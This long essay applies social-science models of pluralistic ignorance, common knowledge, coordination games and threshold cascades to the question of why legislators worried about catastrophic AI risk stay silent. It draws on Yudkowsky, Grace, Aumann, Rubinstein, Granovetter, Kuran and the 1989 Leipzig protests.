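Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in his 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He pointed out that people walk out when an alarm rings but hesitate over smoke from under a door, even though the smoke is stronger evidence of fire, since most alarms are false. He concluded that an alarm works by making it socially safe to react, because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too. In his view, people who hesitate over smoke think they are unsure whether there is a fire, but they are really worried that others believe differently and will find them foolish.

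He then argued that there would be no such alarm for AGI. Whenever a computer does something that seemed to require real intelligence, people can decide that the task was easier than it looked, as they could when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Researchers judge how far off AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. Yudkowsky described a conference panel on which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far away, while two stayed quiet. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people gave tentative answers. He thought the panelists had expressed confidence earlier to please the audience and damp down hype. He concluded that people should act on the evidence they already had, since no alarm was coming.

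Grace (2021), who writes for the research group AI Impacts, agreed with about half of the essay but not with its account of alarms. People often ignore alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who sat with actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited to be told what to do, then moved quickly when a person in a vest told them to leave. People who know that others sometimes ignore alarms can't be sure, when they hear one, that everyone will think it reasonable to leave. Grace thinks that alarms work in several ways, such as waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise, invoking an authority and giving a nervous person something impersonal to point to. Most of these can work a little at a time.

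She also denied that people need one dramatic signal. In her experience, somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person sniffs and agrees, a third gets up to look, and concern grows or fades as they compare impressions. She thinks societies often do the same. Concern about recombinant DNA experiments began with a few scientists and grew, despite opposition from others, until it led to the Asilomar conference. The US banned ozone-damaging chemicals after a 1976 National Academy of Sciences report that drew on work by people who had worried earlier.

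Her third objection is that something other than embarrassment about looking frightened may hold people back. In an earlier experiment by Darley and Latané, people reacted less to an emergency when they knew that others were aware of it, even though the others couldn't see how they responded, so looking scared could not have been the problem. Grace suggests that someone who gets up to leave a group is implicitly asking the others to follow, which is presumptuous for a person of low status. Saying "I'm just an unreasonably cautious person" on the way out should make leaving more embarrassing if the problem is looking afraid, and less if the problem is seeming to give orders. Grace suspects it would help. A junior legislator might likewise find it easier to mention superintelligence as something constituents keep asking about, because that doesn't require any colleague to follow her lead.

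Grace's evidence counts against Yudkowsky's account of how real alarms work, though some of it is weaker than it looks. She quotes tweets about ignored alarms, but few people tweet about leaving a building without fuss. In the filmed rerun, the actors' indifference showed the participant that the alarm had not made leaving normal, and Yudkowsky would expect people to stay in that situation. Most of her historical examples are cases where concern eventually led to action, so they can't show how often slow escalation fails or comes too late. She concedes that this process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI.

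The point they share, that people react less to ambiguous danger when others are present, does survive. Yudkowsky's prediction that no technical milestone would settle the argument has also held up so far. Coxon's resignation and warning, rather than a technical milestone, set off the calls for action in Congress in September 2026, and even then the president talked of a hoax. Grace had expected something like this. She wrote that an announcement by Stephen Hawking that AI was a problem would be more like an alarm than a victory by the Go program AlphaGo would be, because with an announcement somebody else takes responsibility for judging the danger. Her picture of gradual escalation also fits the public record in Congress better than one of paralysis, since a few members spoke up early and dozens followed.

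Legislators also differ from the students in the smoky room, who were strangers with a few minutes to decide. Members of Congress work together for years, eat together and employ people to find out what colleagues think. That should make it harder for them to keep misjudging each other's views, at least on subjects they discuss. They may still have misjudged each other's views on superintelligence because it so rarely came up.

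### What political elites get wrong about others

*Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) comes closer to the case of officials. It used six surveys of the general public, political elites and intellectual elites in the United States and China. All of these groups underestimated how many people held pro-climate positions. Respondents' guesses also leaned toward their own opinions, so false consensus and underestimation occurred together, as in the version of Marsh's chamber where the average guess is six. Republicans consistently underestimated how many other Republicans believed in climate change.

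The errors can be large. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) found that 66 to 80 percent of Americans supported major climate policies, while the average guess put support at 37 to 43 percent. People who work in politics make such mistakes too. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) found that the senior congressional staffers it surveyed systematically misjudged what their constituents wanted. Staffers who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had more distorted impressions.

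These findings make premise 3 more plausible, since they show that experienced people in politics can be badly wrong about what others think. The staffers' reliance on interest groups also suggests how the same mistake could happen with AI. An office that hears about AI mainly from technology companies could easily conclude that hardly anyone worries about extinction.

The staffers were guessing about voters, though, and premise 3 concerns colleagues. A legislator can ask a colleague in the corridor, but her office hears from few of its hundreds of thousands of constituents. Most people also have an opinion on climate change, and pollsters have asked about it for decades. But if most of a legislator's colleagues have barely thought about superintelligence, as was true of the UK parliamentarians ControlAI briefed, she is right to guess that few of them fear it.

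The climate surveys don't settle whether legislators overestimate or underestimate their colleagues' concern about AI either. Miller attributes part of the underestimation of climate concern to the disproportionate media attention that deniers receive. On AI, people who warn of extinction get a lot of attention too, so a legislator who followed the news in September 2026 could have overestimated how many colleagues were alarmed. If Marsh guessed forty and the true number was fifteen, publishing the true number would discourage her.

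The accounts of meetings about AI contain some misjudgments, but many are by people trying to influence legislators. Orpheus wrongly expected ridicule, and the other guests at Soares's dinner were more cautious than the official they were talking to. The dinner resembles the smoke-filled room experiment quite closely, because people who worked on AI risk were watching each other stay calm. The staffers who predicted that nobody would sign ControlAI's statement in the UK were also wrong, though they may have correctly judged what parliamentarians thought at the time and only underestimated how much a briefing would change their minds.

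### What happens when people learn the truth

Mildenberger and Tingley also ran experiments in which people revised their beliefs about what others thought and then reported more support for pro-climate policies in a survey. This does not clearly support premises 4 and 5, in which a corrected estimate changes what officials do. Learning that others favored the policies may have persuaded respondents to favor them too, rather than making them more willing to state an opinion they already held. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by asking for private and public answers both before and after the correction.

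Advocates might most like to repeat the case of Prohibition. Katz and another psychologist, Richard Schanck, wrote in 1938 that its supporters had tried to suppress straw polls, so that even politicians overestimated its popularity, and that it collapsed "like a punctured balloon" once somebody checked objectively. The polls revealed that most people opposed Prohibition, but worried officials may be a minority. If so, they would learn from an accurate count that they had more company than they thought, but they would still lose a vote.

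Corrections usually don't work this well. Miller reports that even when people accept evidence about their peers, they usually revise their estimates only part of the way toward the true figure, because it conflicts with what they seem to see every day. Learning the true figure also doesn't remove every fear. White parents in the 1950s who learned that most of their white neighbors didn't mind their children playing with Black children might still have feared the one neighbor who did. Similarly, a single donor or committee chair could keep a legislator quiet.

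The effect of correcting people's beliefs about their peers also depends on the kind of action. One study that Miller describes corrected college students' beliefs about how many of their peers took sexual risks. Over the next six months, women reported fewer partners and men reported using condoms more, but neither reported talking more with partners about safe sex, even though this had been one of their goals. The awkward conversation was harder to change than the private decision. Similarly, a legislator may find it easier to add her name to a bill with many sponsors than to tell an interviewer that AI could kill everyone.

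## Common knowledge: why a public signal differs from many private ones

Suppose a visitor privately shows Helen Marsh that forty members of her chamber fear an AI catastrophe. She now knows how many of her colleagues are worried, but she can't tell whether the others have heard the number too, and those who haven't will probably keep quiet. If the visitor had read the number out to the whole chamber, she would know that everyone had heard it and that they knew she had. A public statement may therefore get members to speak up when any number of private briefings would not.

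### Levels of knowing

A fact is shared knowledge when everyone in a group knows it, even if each person thinks nobody else does. The philosopher David Lewis, in his 1969 book *Convention*, argued that people need more than this to keep to a convention such as a common language. Each has to expect the others to follow it, expect them to expect the same of her, and so on. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, put the idea into mathematics. For the fact that Marsh and a colleague, Tom Reid, are both worried about AI, the levels are:

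1. Both know that both are worried.
2. Both know that both know it.
3. Both know that both know that both know it.

If K(A) stands for "everyone knows A", then shared knowledge of A requires only K(A), while common knowledge requires K(A), K(K(A)), K(K(K(A))) and so on without end.

Nobody can think through every level of an endless list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), Lewis argued that people only need a reason to believe each level, and that a public event can supply it. Everyone must know that the event happened, anyone who knows this must be able to tell that the others know it too, and all must be able to draw the same conclusion from it. These conditions hold if Reid tells a committee he is worried while Marsh sits beside him, but not if Marsh reads his remark in a transcript that evening, because Reid may not know that she read it.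 Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", since what a group commonly believes can be false.

An old puzzle shows how announcing a fact that everybody already knows can change what they do. Two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, and that he will keep ringing a bell until anyone who is messy has wiped her face. Neither moves at the first ring. Both reach for a napkin at the second, because each has realized that the other would have wiped at the first ring if she had seen a clean face. Before the cook spoke, both knew that at least one face was messy, but neither could be sure that the other knew.

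Aumann also proved that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. If Marsh and Reid shared the same priors, and Marsh openly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent while Reid openly put it at 40, at least one of them would have to revise their estimate. Real legislators start from different assumptions and can go on disagreeing, but exchanging opinions openly may still change them.

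### Two worried officials

Marsh and Reid must each decide, on the same morning and without seeing the other's choice, whether to speak publicly about AI catastrophe. If both speak, each gains 3. If only one speaks, that person loses 6. Silence is worth 0, and an official who isn't worried never speaks. If Marsh thinks Reid will speak with probability q, her expected payoff from speaking is

3q − 6(1 − q) = 9q − 6

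This is zero when q is 2/3, so she gains from speaking only if she thinks Reid is more than two-thirds likely to speak too.

At the start, each official thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other is worried. Even if every worried official spoke, the expected payoff from speaking would be 9 × 0.4 − 6, or −2.4, so both stay silent.

Now an aide tells Marsh in private that Reid is worried, and tells Reid in private that Marsh is. Marsh now knows Reid's opinion, but she also needs to know what he believes about hers. If the aide hasn't talked to Reid, he still puts the chance that she is worried at 40 percent and will keep quiet. If she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the aide has talked to him, her expected payoff from speaking is 9 × 0.5 − 6, or −1.5, even if Reid would certainly speak after hearing the news. She stays silent, and Reid, reasoning in the same way, does too,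 even though each knows that the other is worried.

The aide could go back to Marsh and Reid separately and tell each that the other knows they are worried. Marsh would then know that Reid knows about her. But the day before, she knew Reid was worried and still kept quiet, because she doubted that he knew about her. Reid may now be in the same position, doubting that she knows about him. She does better to stay silent unless she is at least two-thirds sure that the aide has also gone back to him and that he will act on what he heard.

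Finally, the aide tells Marsh and Reid together that both are worried, and each sees the other hear it. Each now gains 3 by speaking if they expect the other to speak.

However, if Marsh expects Reid to stay silent, she still loses 6 by speaking. Both speaking and both staying silent are now equilibria, meaning that neither person would gain by changing their choice alone. Before the announcement, only silence was an equilibrium. The announcement therefore allows them to speak but doesn't ensure that they will. If Marsh treats Reid's choice as a coin toss, her expected payoff from speaking is still −1.5. She would do better if the aide had also proposed that they both speak on Tuesday, because she needs grounds to expect that Reid will speak, and knowing that he is worried gives her only part of them.

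### When nearly common knowledge is enough

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published the electronic mail game, which shows how badly a long exchange of private messages can fail. The game can be applied to the two officials, with the same payoffs. Suppose everyone knows that Reid is worried, but only Marsh knows whether she is worried too. Reid thinks there is a 40 percent chance that she is. If she is worried, her computer sends him an email. His computer automatically confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

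If Reid gets no email from Marsh, she is almost certainly not worried, so he stays silent. Suppose Marsh is worried but gets no confirmation. Either her email was lost, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and his confirmation was lost, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The chance that her email was lost is therefore 0.01/0.0199, or just over 50 percent, and in that case he stays silent. So the chance that he will speak is below 50 percent, which is less than two-thirds, and she stays silent too.

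Suppose Reid gets her email and his computer replies, but he receives no further message. By the same arithmetic, his reply probably never reached Marsh, in which case she stays silent for the reason just given, so he stays silent too. The same argument applies after each further message. Even after seventeen messages, when both know that both know, many times over, that Marsh is worried, silence is still the only rational choice. If her worry were common knowledge, both could speak and gain 3.

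Rubinstein thought that this conflicted with how people would behave. One explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Harvey Lederman, is that the players need not assume that they are both perfectly rational. If Marsh has one confirmation and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Reid will speak once he has read her email, without working through the chain, her expected payoff from speaking is 9 × 0.8 − 6, or 1.2, so she should speak. Lederman concludes that people can coordinate without common knowledge. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) takes the more usual position that common knowledge is crucial for groups to coordinate safely.

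Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a less demanding standard that replaces knowledge with belief of at least some probability p. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, defines an event as common p-belief if both people think it at least p likely, both think it at least p likely that both think so, and so on. Monderer and Samet showed that if p is high enough, people can coordinate almost as they would with common knowledge.

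Suppose the aide makes the announcement at a noisy reception, and each official who hears it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the other heard it too. Whenever both have heard it, each is at least 90 percent sure that both have. It follows that each is also at least 90 percent sure that the other is at least 90 percent sure, and so on for all the higher levels. If officials who hear the announcement speak, Marsh's expected payoff from speaking is 9 × 0.9 − 6, or 2.1. If noise lowered the chance to 60 percent, the payoff would be −0.6 and they would stay silent. The announcement only has to be public enough that each official who hears it thinks the chance that the other heard it is above two-thirds.

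The emails fail because whoever is waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely than not that the last message was lost. Morris proved that when p is above one-half, two people can be nearly sure of each level in turn (she is nearly sure that he is nearly sure, and so on) and still never reach common p-belief, while below one-half such chains nearly always suffice. So the more an official stands to lose by speaking alone, the more she needs a public signal. If speaking alone cost Marsh 2.5 instead of 6, she would need only about a 45 percent chance that Reid would join her, and her first email could be enough, because even without a confirmation she would put the chance that he had received it at almost 50 percent.

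### Who heard it together

In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) applied this reasoning to ceremonies and other public events. According to *Beyond unison*, a study of joint music-making, he argued that public rituals serve to generate common knowledge, and that people need common knowledge rather than accurate private information when they could settle on more than one pattern of behavior. A large public ceremony lets each person in the crowd see that the others are watching.

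Chwe also modeled how people's willingness to act together depends on who has talked to whom. Suppose four legislators sit around a square table, each willing to speak if at least two of the others do. Each has talked candidly with the neighbors on either side but not with the person opposite. One of them, Marsh, knows that she and both her neighbors are willing, which is enough for the three of them to speak. But her left-hand neighbor has never talked to her right-hand neighbor. If the legislator opposite Marsh is unwilling, her left-hand neighbor knows of only one willing colleague, Marsh, and will stay silent. Marsh can't rule this out, so she stays silent, and the others do too for the same reason.

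If instead three of the four have all talked with one another, and the fourth has talked with only one of them, those three have common knowledge of their own willingness and can speak. Both arrangements involve four conversations. A small caucus that meets together therefore doesn't need a public statement. But Chwe assumed that when several equilibria are possible, people settle on the one in which the most people act, so he assumed an answer to the question that the aide's announcement left open for Marsh and Reid.

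*Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups of more than two, showing that coordination can still fail when members hold overlapping public meetings but never all meet together. This matters for any campaign that briefs legislators one office at a time. Each briefing can change what a member believes, but a member who leaves one doesn't know what happened in the next.

### What people do in experiments

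*Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) discusses a thought experiment in which a professor offers each of her students $10 if they all write down the same US state, other than the one they are in, without communicating. Maine is the obvious choice if she first tells the class that she grew up there, but not if she whispers it to each student and adds that she is telling nobody else. She can also whisper to each student about what the others know, for example that she has told everyone but that each of the others thinks nobody else knows. However many such layers she adds, the whispers never seem quite as open as the announcement.

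Lederman points out that this may have nothing to do with missing levels. Whispers like these are bizarre and hard to follow, and a student who follows hers may doubt that the others followed theirs. In experiments on memory for such reports, people did little better than chance once six attitudes were nested. On this account, a public announcement works because everyone finds it easy to understand.

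In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested how knowing what a partner knows affects people's willingness to cooperate. They ran four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played a butcher or a baker, who could work alone for a small, certain profit or try to make hot dogs and buns together for a larger one. Trying for the larger profit paid only if the partner also tried. Some participants learned that conditions were good but not whether their partner knew. Others also learned that the partner knew, or that the partner knew that they knew. In the common-knowledge condition, a loudspeaker broadcast the information to both.

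Thomas told the Harvard Gazette in *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15 percent of people tried to work together with private knowledge, 50 percent with shared knowledge and 85 percent with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports slightly different figures from a 2016 talk by Pinker: about 10 percent, just under half and about 90 percent.

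If Marsh expected Reid to behave like these participants, her expected payoff would be −1.5 with shared knowledge and 9 × 0.85 − 6, or 1.65, with common knowledge. She would therefore speak only with the loudspeaker. But half of the participants took the risk without it, so private assurances were still useful. About 15 percent held back even with it, which fits the idea that an announcement only permits coordination. The participants also knew exactly what they would earn from each outcome. An official has to guess the consequences of speaking, but can ask a colleague what he plans to do.

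A public signal might also prompt people to act without any thought about who knows what, as the full moon prompts coral to spawn. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, therefore asked people directly what they inferred. In their first study, 60 participants read stories such as one about two neighbors, Edward and Sally, and a car crash. When the characters had witnessed an event together, participants were on average 76 percent certain of beliefs with two layers of knowing ("Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash") and still 72.5 percent certain at six layers. Participants then read a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could follow, and were asked whether such beliefs were justified however many layers there were. About 63 percent agreed when the event was public, compared with 23 percent when only one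 character knew that the other knew. In a second study, with cartoons and 57 participants, 89.5 percent agreed when the event was public and 17.5 percent when each character had seen it privately.

People do infer deep common knowledge from public events, roughly as Lewis proposed. But a substantial minority also inferred it where they had no grounds to, and two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the second study, though the third caught it. After a run of candid private conversations, a legislator might likewise assume that everyone now knows how worried everyone is, speak up, and find that no one backs her.

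Pinker's 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* extends the idea from games like these to money, power and everyday life. His *From Game Theory to Gossip* presents the logic of common knowledge as a guide to how people think about one another's thoughts. The range of examples makes it more plausible that common knowledge matters in legislatures too, but because the idea fits so many situations, each one needs separate evidence.

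### Whether officials are playing this game

Thomas distinguishes problems of knowledge, where people would gain by acting together but don't know enough about one another's beliefs, from problems of motivation, where somebody must give something up for others' benefit. Common knowledge helps with problems of knowledge. Small changes to Marsh's payoffs would make hers a different kind of problem.

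| Type of official | Both speak | Speaks alone | Silent while the other speaks | Effect of announcing that both are worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs company | 3 | −6 | 0 | Makes joint speech possible |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 0 | None: speaks anyway |
| Civil servant bound by a department's position | −6 | −6 | 0 | None: stays silent anyway |
| Free rider | 3 | −6 | 4 | None: leaves it to the other |

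Brad Sherman seems more like the secure official than like Marsh, since he could expect few others to join him when he spoke up in 2007. The free rider wants a law on AI but would rather somebody else took the criticism for proposing it. If Reid speaks, she gets much of the benefit while keeping quiet, and if he doesn't, she would lose 6 by speaking. She therefore stays silent either way, however much the two know about each other.

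The officials who, by Soares's account, agree with him but feel powerless alone need others to speak with them, though perhaps not many. If speaking alone only wastes effort, a loss of 1, the threshold is 1/4, so they would be willing to speak even at the original 40 percent if they expected worried colleagues to speak too.

Legislators can also avoid the risk of speaking alone by using a joint letter, which an aide circulates and promises to release only if both officials sign. Marsh then never has to speak alone, so signing is worthwhile however unlikely she thinks Reid is to join her. Someone still has to start the letter, and it might leak. But joint letters and bills with several sponsors are common in legislatures, so if worried legislators go for years without using them, something other than a failure to coordinate is probably stopping them.

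Some officials may not want common knowledge. In his talk, Pinker gave the example of a driver stopped for speeding. If the driver openly offers a bribe, a corrupt officer will let him go, but an honest one will arrest him. If he only hints that they could settle the matter on the spot, a corrupt officer will still let him go, while an honest one can't prove he was offering a bribe and will just write the ticket. Marsh can hint in the same way by telling Reid that she has been reading some alarming things about AI. Reid will understand if he shares her fear, and if he scoffs, she can say she was talking about jobs.

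Hinting protects the speaker, but it also makes common knowledge harder to establish. Pinker and James Lee had people read scenes containing a bribe, a threat or a sexual proposition. When the speaker only hinted, readers grew less certain with each further layer of what one character thought the other thought, but they stayed certain throughout when the speaker was blunt. So Reid may be fairly sure what Marsh meant, but less sure that she knows he understood. Much like the aide's private messages, her hint doesn't create common knowledge between them.

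Deniable talk also lets an official avoid obligations. If Marsh's committee openly agreed that AI might kill everyone, voters could reasonably ask what it was doing about it. Nobody has to answer for the lack of a bill if each member has only confided the fear to a friend or an advocate. Members of Congress who praised Soares's book in private but declined to endorse it avoided having to answer for their inaction, whatever their reasons. An official who wants to avoid this may decline to sign anything, even when she knows that her colleagues share her view and know that she holds it.

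## Thresholds and cascades: how silence can end suddenly

Helen Marsh and Tom Reid, the two worried officials, had to decide on the same morning without seeing each other's choice. Legislators more often speak one after another, so each can wait until a certain number of colleagues, their threshold, have spoken. If a group has the right mix of thresholds, one speech can set off a chain that ends a long silence within days, although nobody has changed their mind.

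In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That number is the person's threshold, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. Granovetter then replaced the person with threshold 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody will join just one rioter, so the riot ends there. Reporters would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the crowds differ by only one person.

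### Ten officials

Ten officials all privately fear an AI catastrophe. Each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak publicly before they will, which depends on how much they value honesty and fear for their reputation. The thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The official with threshold 0 gives a speech, but nobody follows because each of the others is waiting for at least two colleagues to speak.

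If one of the officials with threshold 2 becomes willing to follow a single colleague, the thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. The first official to speak prompts a second, those two prompt a third, and so on until all ten have spoken. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) compares the same group of ten evenly spaced thresholds with a group whose thresholds form two clusters, where the chain stops for good at five.

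In another chamber of ten, only three officials are worried, with thresholds 0, 1 and 2. The other seven see nothing to warn about and will never speak. The three worried officials speak in turn and nobody follows, which reveals how weak their support is. The other seven may now feel more comfortable ignoring the subject than before.

An outsider could easily misread this result. Ten worried officials with thresholds 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9 would also stop at three, because none of the other seven is willing to be fourth. The roughly 20 members of Congress in the LessWrong count could likewise be nearly everyone who was worried or the start of a much longer chain.

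Granovetter wrote the process as

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of people who have acted by step t, and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are r or lower. The process stops when F(r) equals r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. Knowing only the average is therefore not enough to predict the outcome. Macy and Evtushenko credit Granovetter with shifting attention from a group's average level of interest to how that interest is distributed.

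Complete cascades are fragile, though. Granovetter imagined a city in which 1 percent of people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and random crowds of 100 gather. In about half of these crowds, nobody riots or only one person does, usually because the crowd contains nobody willing to start. Friendships can also stop a cascade. In simulations where people gave extra weight to what their friends did, the most common outcome for a crowd with exactly one person at each threshold fell from 100 rioters to one. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) describes how a chain with a single instigator stops near the start when too few people have low thresholds, and *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) emphasizes that a large cascade needs suitable thresholds at every intermediate stage. Legislators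 pay much more attention to some colleagues than to others, so a cascade through a whole chamber is probably rarer than the example with evenly spaced thresholds suggests.

### Expectations and revolutions

Even a false rumor could have started the chain among the first ten officials. If they all believe that two colleagues have spoken, the two officials with threshold 2 speak. Three people have then actually spoken, which is enough for the official with threshold 3, and the rest follow. No rumor could do this in the chamber with three worried officials, because the other seven have no hidden worry to reveal.

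Kuran built expectations of this kind into his 1989 model of revolutions. Three of his examples involve governments that look equally secure from outside. In one, nobody openly opposes the government, but if people come to expect that more than 20 percent will, opposition grows until it includes everyone. In another, the expected share has to pass 50 percent, and opposition then settles at 80 percent. In the third, no change in expectations, however large, can start a revolution.

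Kuran measured the difference with a number he called revolutionary potential. He took the support the opposition would gain in a revolution, subtracted the jump in expectations needed to start it, and divided the result by the most support the opposition could gain. The potentials in the three examples are 0.8, 0.3 and 0. A growing private wish for change can raise the potential, but in his model it can't start a revolution by itself, because even the angriest people may still be waiting for others to speak out.

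In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. People who hid their hostility to their governments misled one another about the chances of an uprising, which gave those governments an "aura of invincibility".

### Leipzig in 1989

The best-documented case comes from Leipzig, in communist East Germany. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1994) studied 42 Monday demonstrations held there in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. She drew on newspapers, participants' diaries and opinion polls, some of which most East Germans had never heard about.

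The first march, on September 25, 1989, drew about 5,000 people (Museum in der Runden Ecke, *September 25, 1989*). Up to 20,000 marched on October 2 (Museum in der Runden Ecke, *October 2, 1989*), 70,000 on October 9 (Museum in der Runden Ecke, *October 9, 1989*), and an estimated 250,000 on October 23 (German History in Documents and Images, *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*). Turnout peaked on November 6 at more than 300,000 (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*) or up to 500,000 (Museum in der Runden Ecke, *November 6, 1989*), and the Berlin Wall fell that week. Before that autumn, East Germany had seen no mass demonstrations since 1953, when the state violently suppressed a revolt by 500,000 people.

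Lohmann argued that the marches undermined the regime by publicly revealing how bad it was, and that they slowly died out as people had less to learn from them. In her theory, people respond to how far turnout exceeds their expectations, and they discount protesters they regard as extremists. If legislators reason the same way, they would learn much more from a speech by a cautious committee chair than from another by Brad Sherman, whose views are well known.

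The turnout figures show that a quiet population can fill the streets within weeks, but they aren't enough to establish that each week's crowd caused the next, because other things were changing too. Granovetter illustrated this problem with an example from Max Weber, in which pedestrians all open their umbrellas at once, mostly in response to the rain rather than to each other. In Leipzig, the shared cause could have been the flight of tens of thousands of East Germans to the West that summer, which the museum says prompted people who stayed to protest more openly.

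The danger of marching also changed. *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig (October 9, 1989)*, from German History in Documents and Images, reports that the authorities had expected and prepared for violence that day, but local leaders chose restraint. The German broadcaster DW reports that West German television coverage then encouraged more people to join. Much of the later growth may therefore have come from a lower risk for everyone. The growth before October 9 is better evidence of a cascade, since turnout rose fourteenfold in two weeks while protesters still had good reason to fear a crackdown.

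Nobody measured the marchers' thresholds at the time. In late 1990 the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents, many of whom said they had believed their own actions made a difference. Lohmann objected that these people already knew the protests had succeeded, and might have answered differently if the protests had failed. Opp replied that surveys are still a much better guide to the protesters' attitudes than Lohmann's formal model, which he thought relied on unrealistic assumptions and too little evidence. Both criticisms seem fair, so the marchers' reasons remain uncertain.

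### Three kinds of cascade

In explaining the events of 1989, Kuran emphasizes people revealing opinions they had hidden, while Lohmann emphasizes people learning about the regime. To an observer on the street, the two processes would look much the same. Several different processes could also have led to the calls for action in Congress in September 2026.

In a preference cascade, each person who speaks makes it safe for others to voice an opinion they already held. If ten officials speak for this reason, their agreement is good evidence of what officials already thought, at least until alarm becomes so popular that skeptics start to feign it. Their agreement is evidence about AI only to the extent that they formed their opinions separately and on good grounds. If they all got their opinions from the same book, their agreement provides little evidence beyond what is in the book.

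An informational cascade is a different process, in which people copy others because the others seem to know something. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a journal referee who learns that two other journals have rejected a paper. She may reasonably reject it even if she rather likes it. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model of herd behavior the same year.

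In the model, people choose in turn, and each sees what the earlier ones chose but not their evidence. Suppose officials are deciding whether a warning about AI is sound, and each has private evidence that points the right way 60 percent of the time. The first official follows her own evidence. If the second agrees with her, the third should join them even if his evidence points the other way, because the first two probably have more evidence between them than he does. Everyone after him is in the same position. An observer therefore learns nothing from any choice after the second, so a hundred endorsements are no stronger evidence than the first two.

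With evidence of this quality, the paper's formula implies a 37 percent chance that the group agrees on the wrong answer. If 100 officials instead voted at the same time, each relying only on their own evidence, the majority would be wrong about 2 percent of the time.

An informational cascade rests on little evidence, so a little more can overturn it. Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008) point out that a person with much better evidence than the others should always follow that evidence, whatever the crowd has done. In laboratory experiments, cascades form later than the theory predicts, and participants often break short ones. A preference cascade should be harder to overturn, since people who have said what they think have no obvious reason to take it back unless saying it becomes dangerous again.

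Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a chain reaction in which people find a claim more plausible the more often it comes up in public discussion. Some people repeat the claim because they have come to believe it, and others to stay in good standing. If ten officials warn about rogue AI after a month of headlines, their agreement may reflect little more than the headlines.

Kuran and Sunstein also describe activists who try to start such cascades to advance their agendas. Groups that warn of extinction could do this, and so could companies that keep telling lawmakers the fears are overblown. A claim spread by an availability cascade may still be true, so people who want to know whether it is should look at the evidence behind it rather than at how many people repeat it.

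All three explanations can apply to a single burst of speeches. The first officials to speak might have been worried for years, the next might assume that the first know something, and the last might be reacting to repeated headlines. Only the first group would have been hiding a worry, as the shared-concern explanation requires.

### Explaining everything afterward

A skeptic can object that this theory fits any outcome. If ten officials speak, its defenders can say that enough people had already spoken to meet each one's threshold, and if only one speaks, that nobody else's threshold was low enough to follow. Granovetter conceded that thresholds are hard to measure with confidence before people act. Researchers can infer them afterward from the order in which people acted, but he called this procedure "tautological".

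Even someone who knew what everybody wanted might be unable to predict what they would do. Lohmann described ten people whose government will fall if at least three of them revolt. Each knows what she would lose by taking part, but not what the others would lose. With the same people and the same potential losses, the model has three equilibria. In one, nobody ever takes part. In another, each person has about a 4 percent chance of taking part. In the third, each has about a 28 percent chance, and the government falls about 57 percent of the time.

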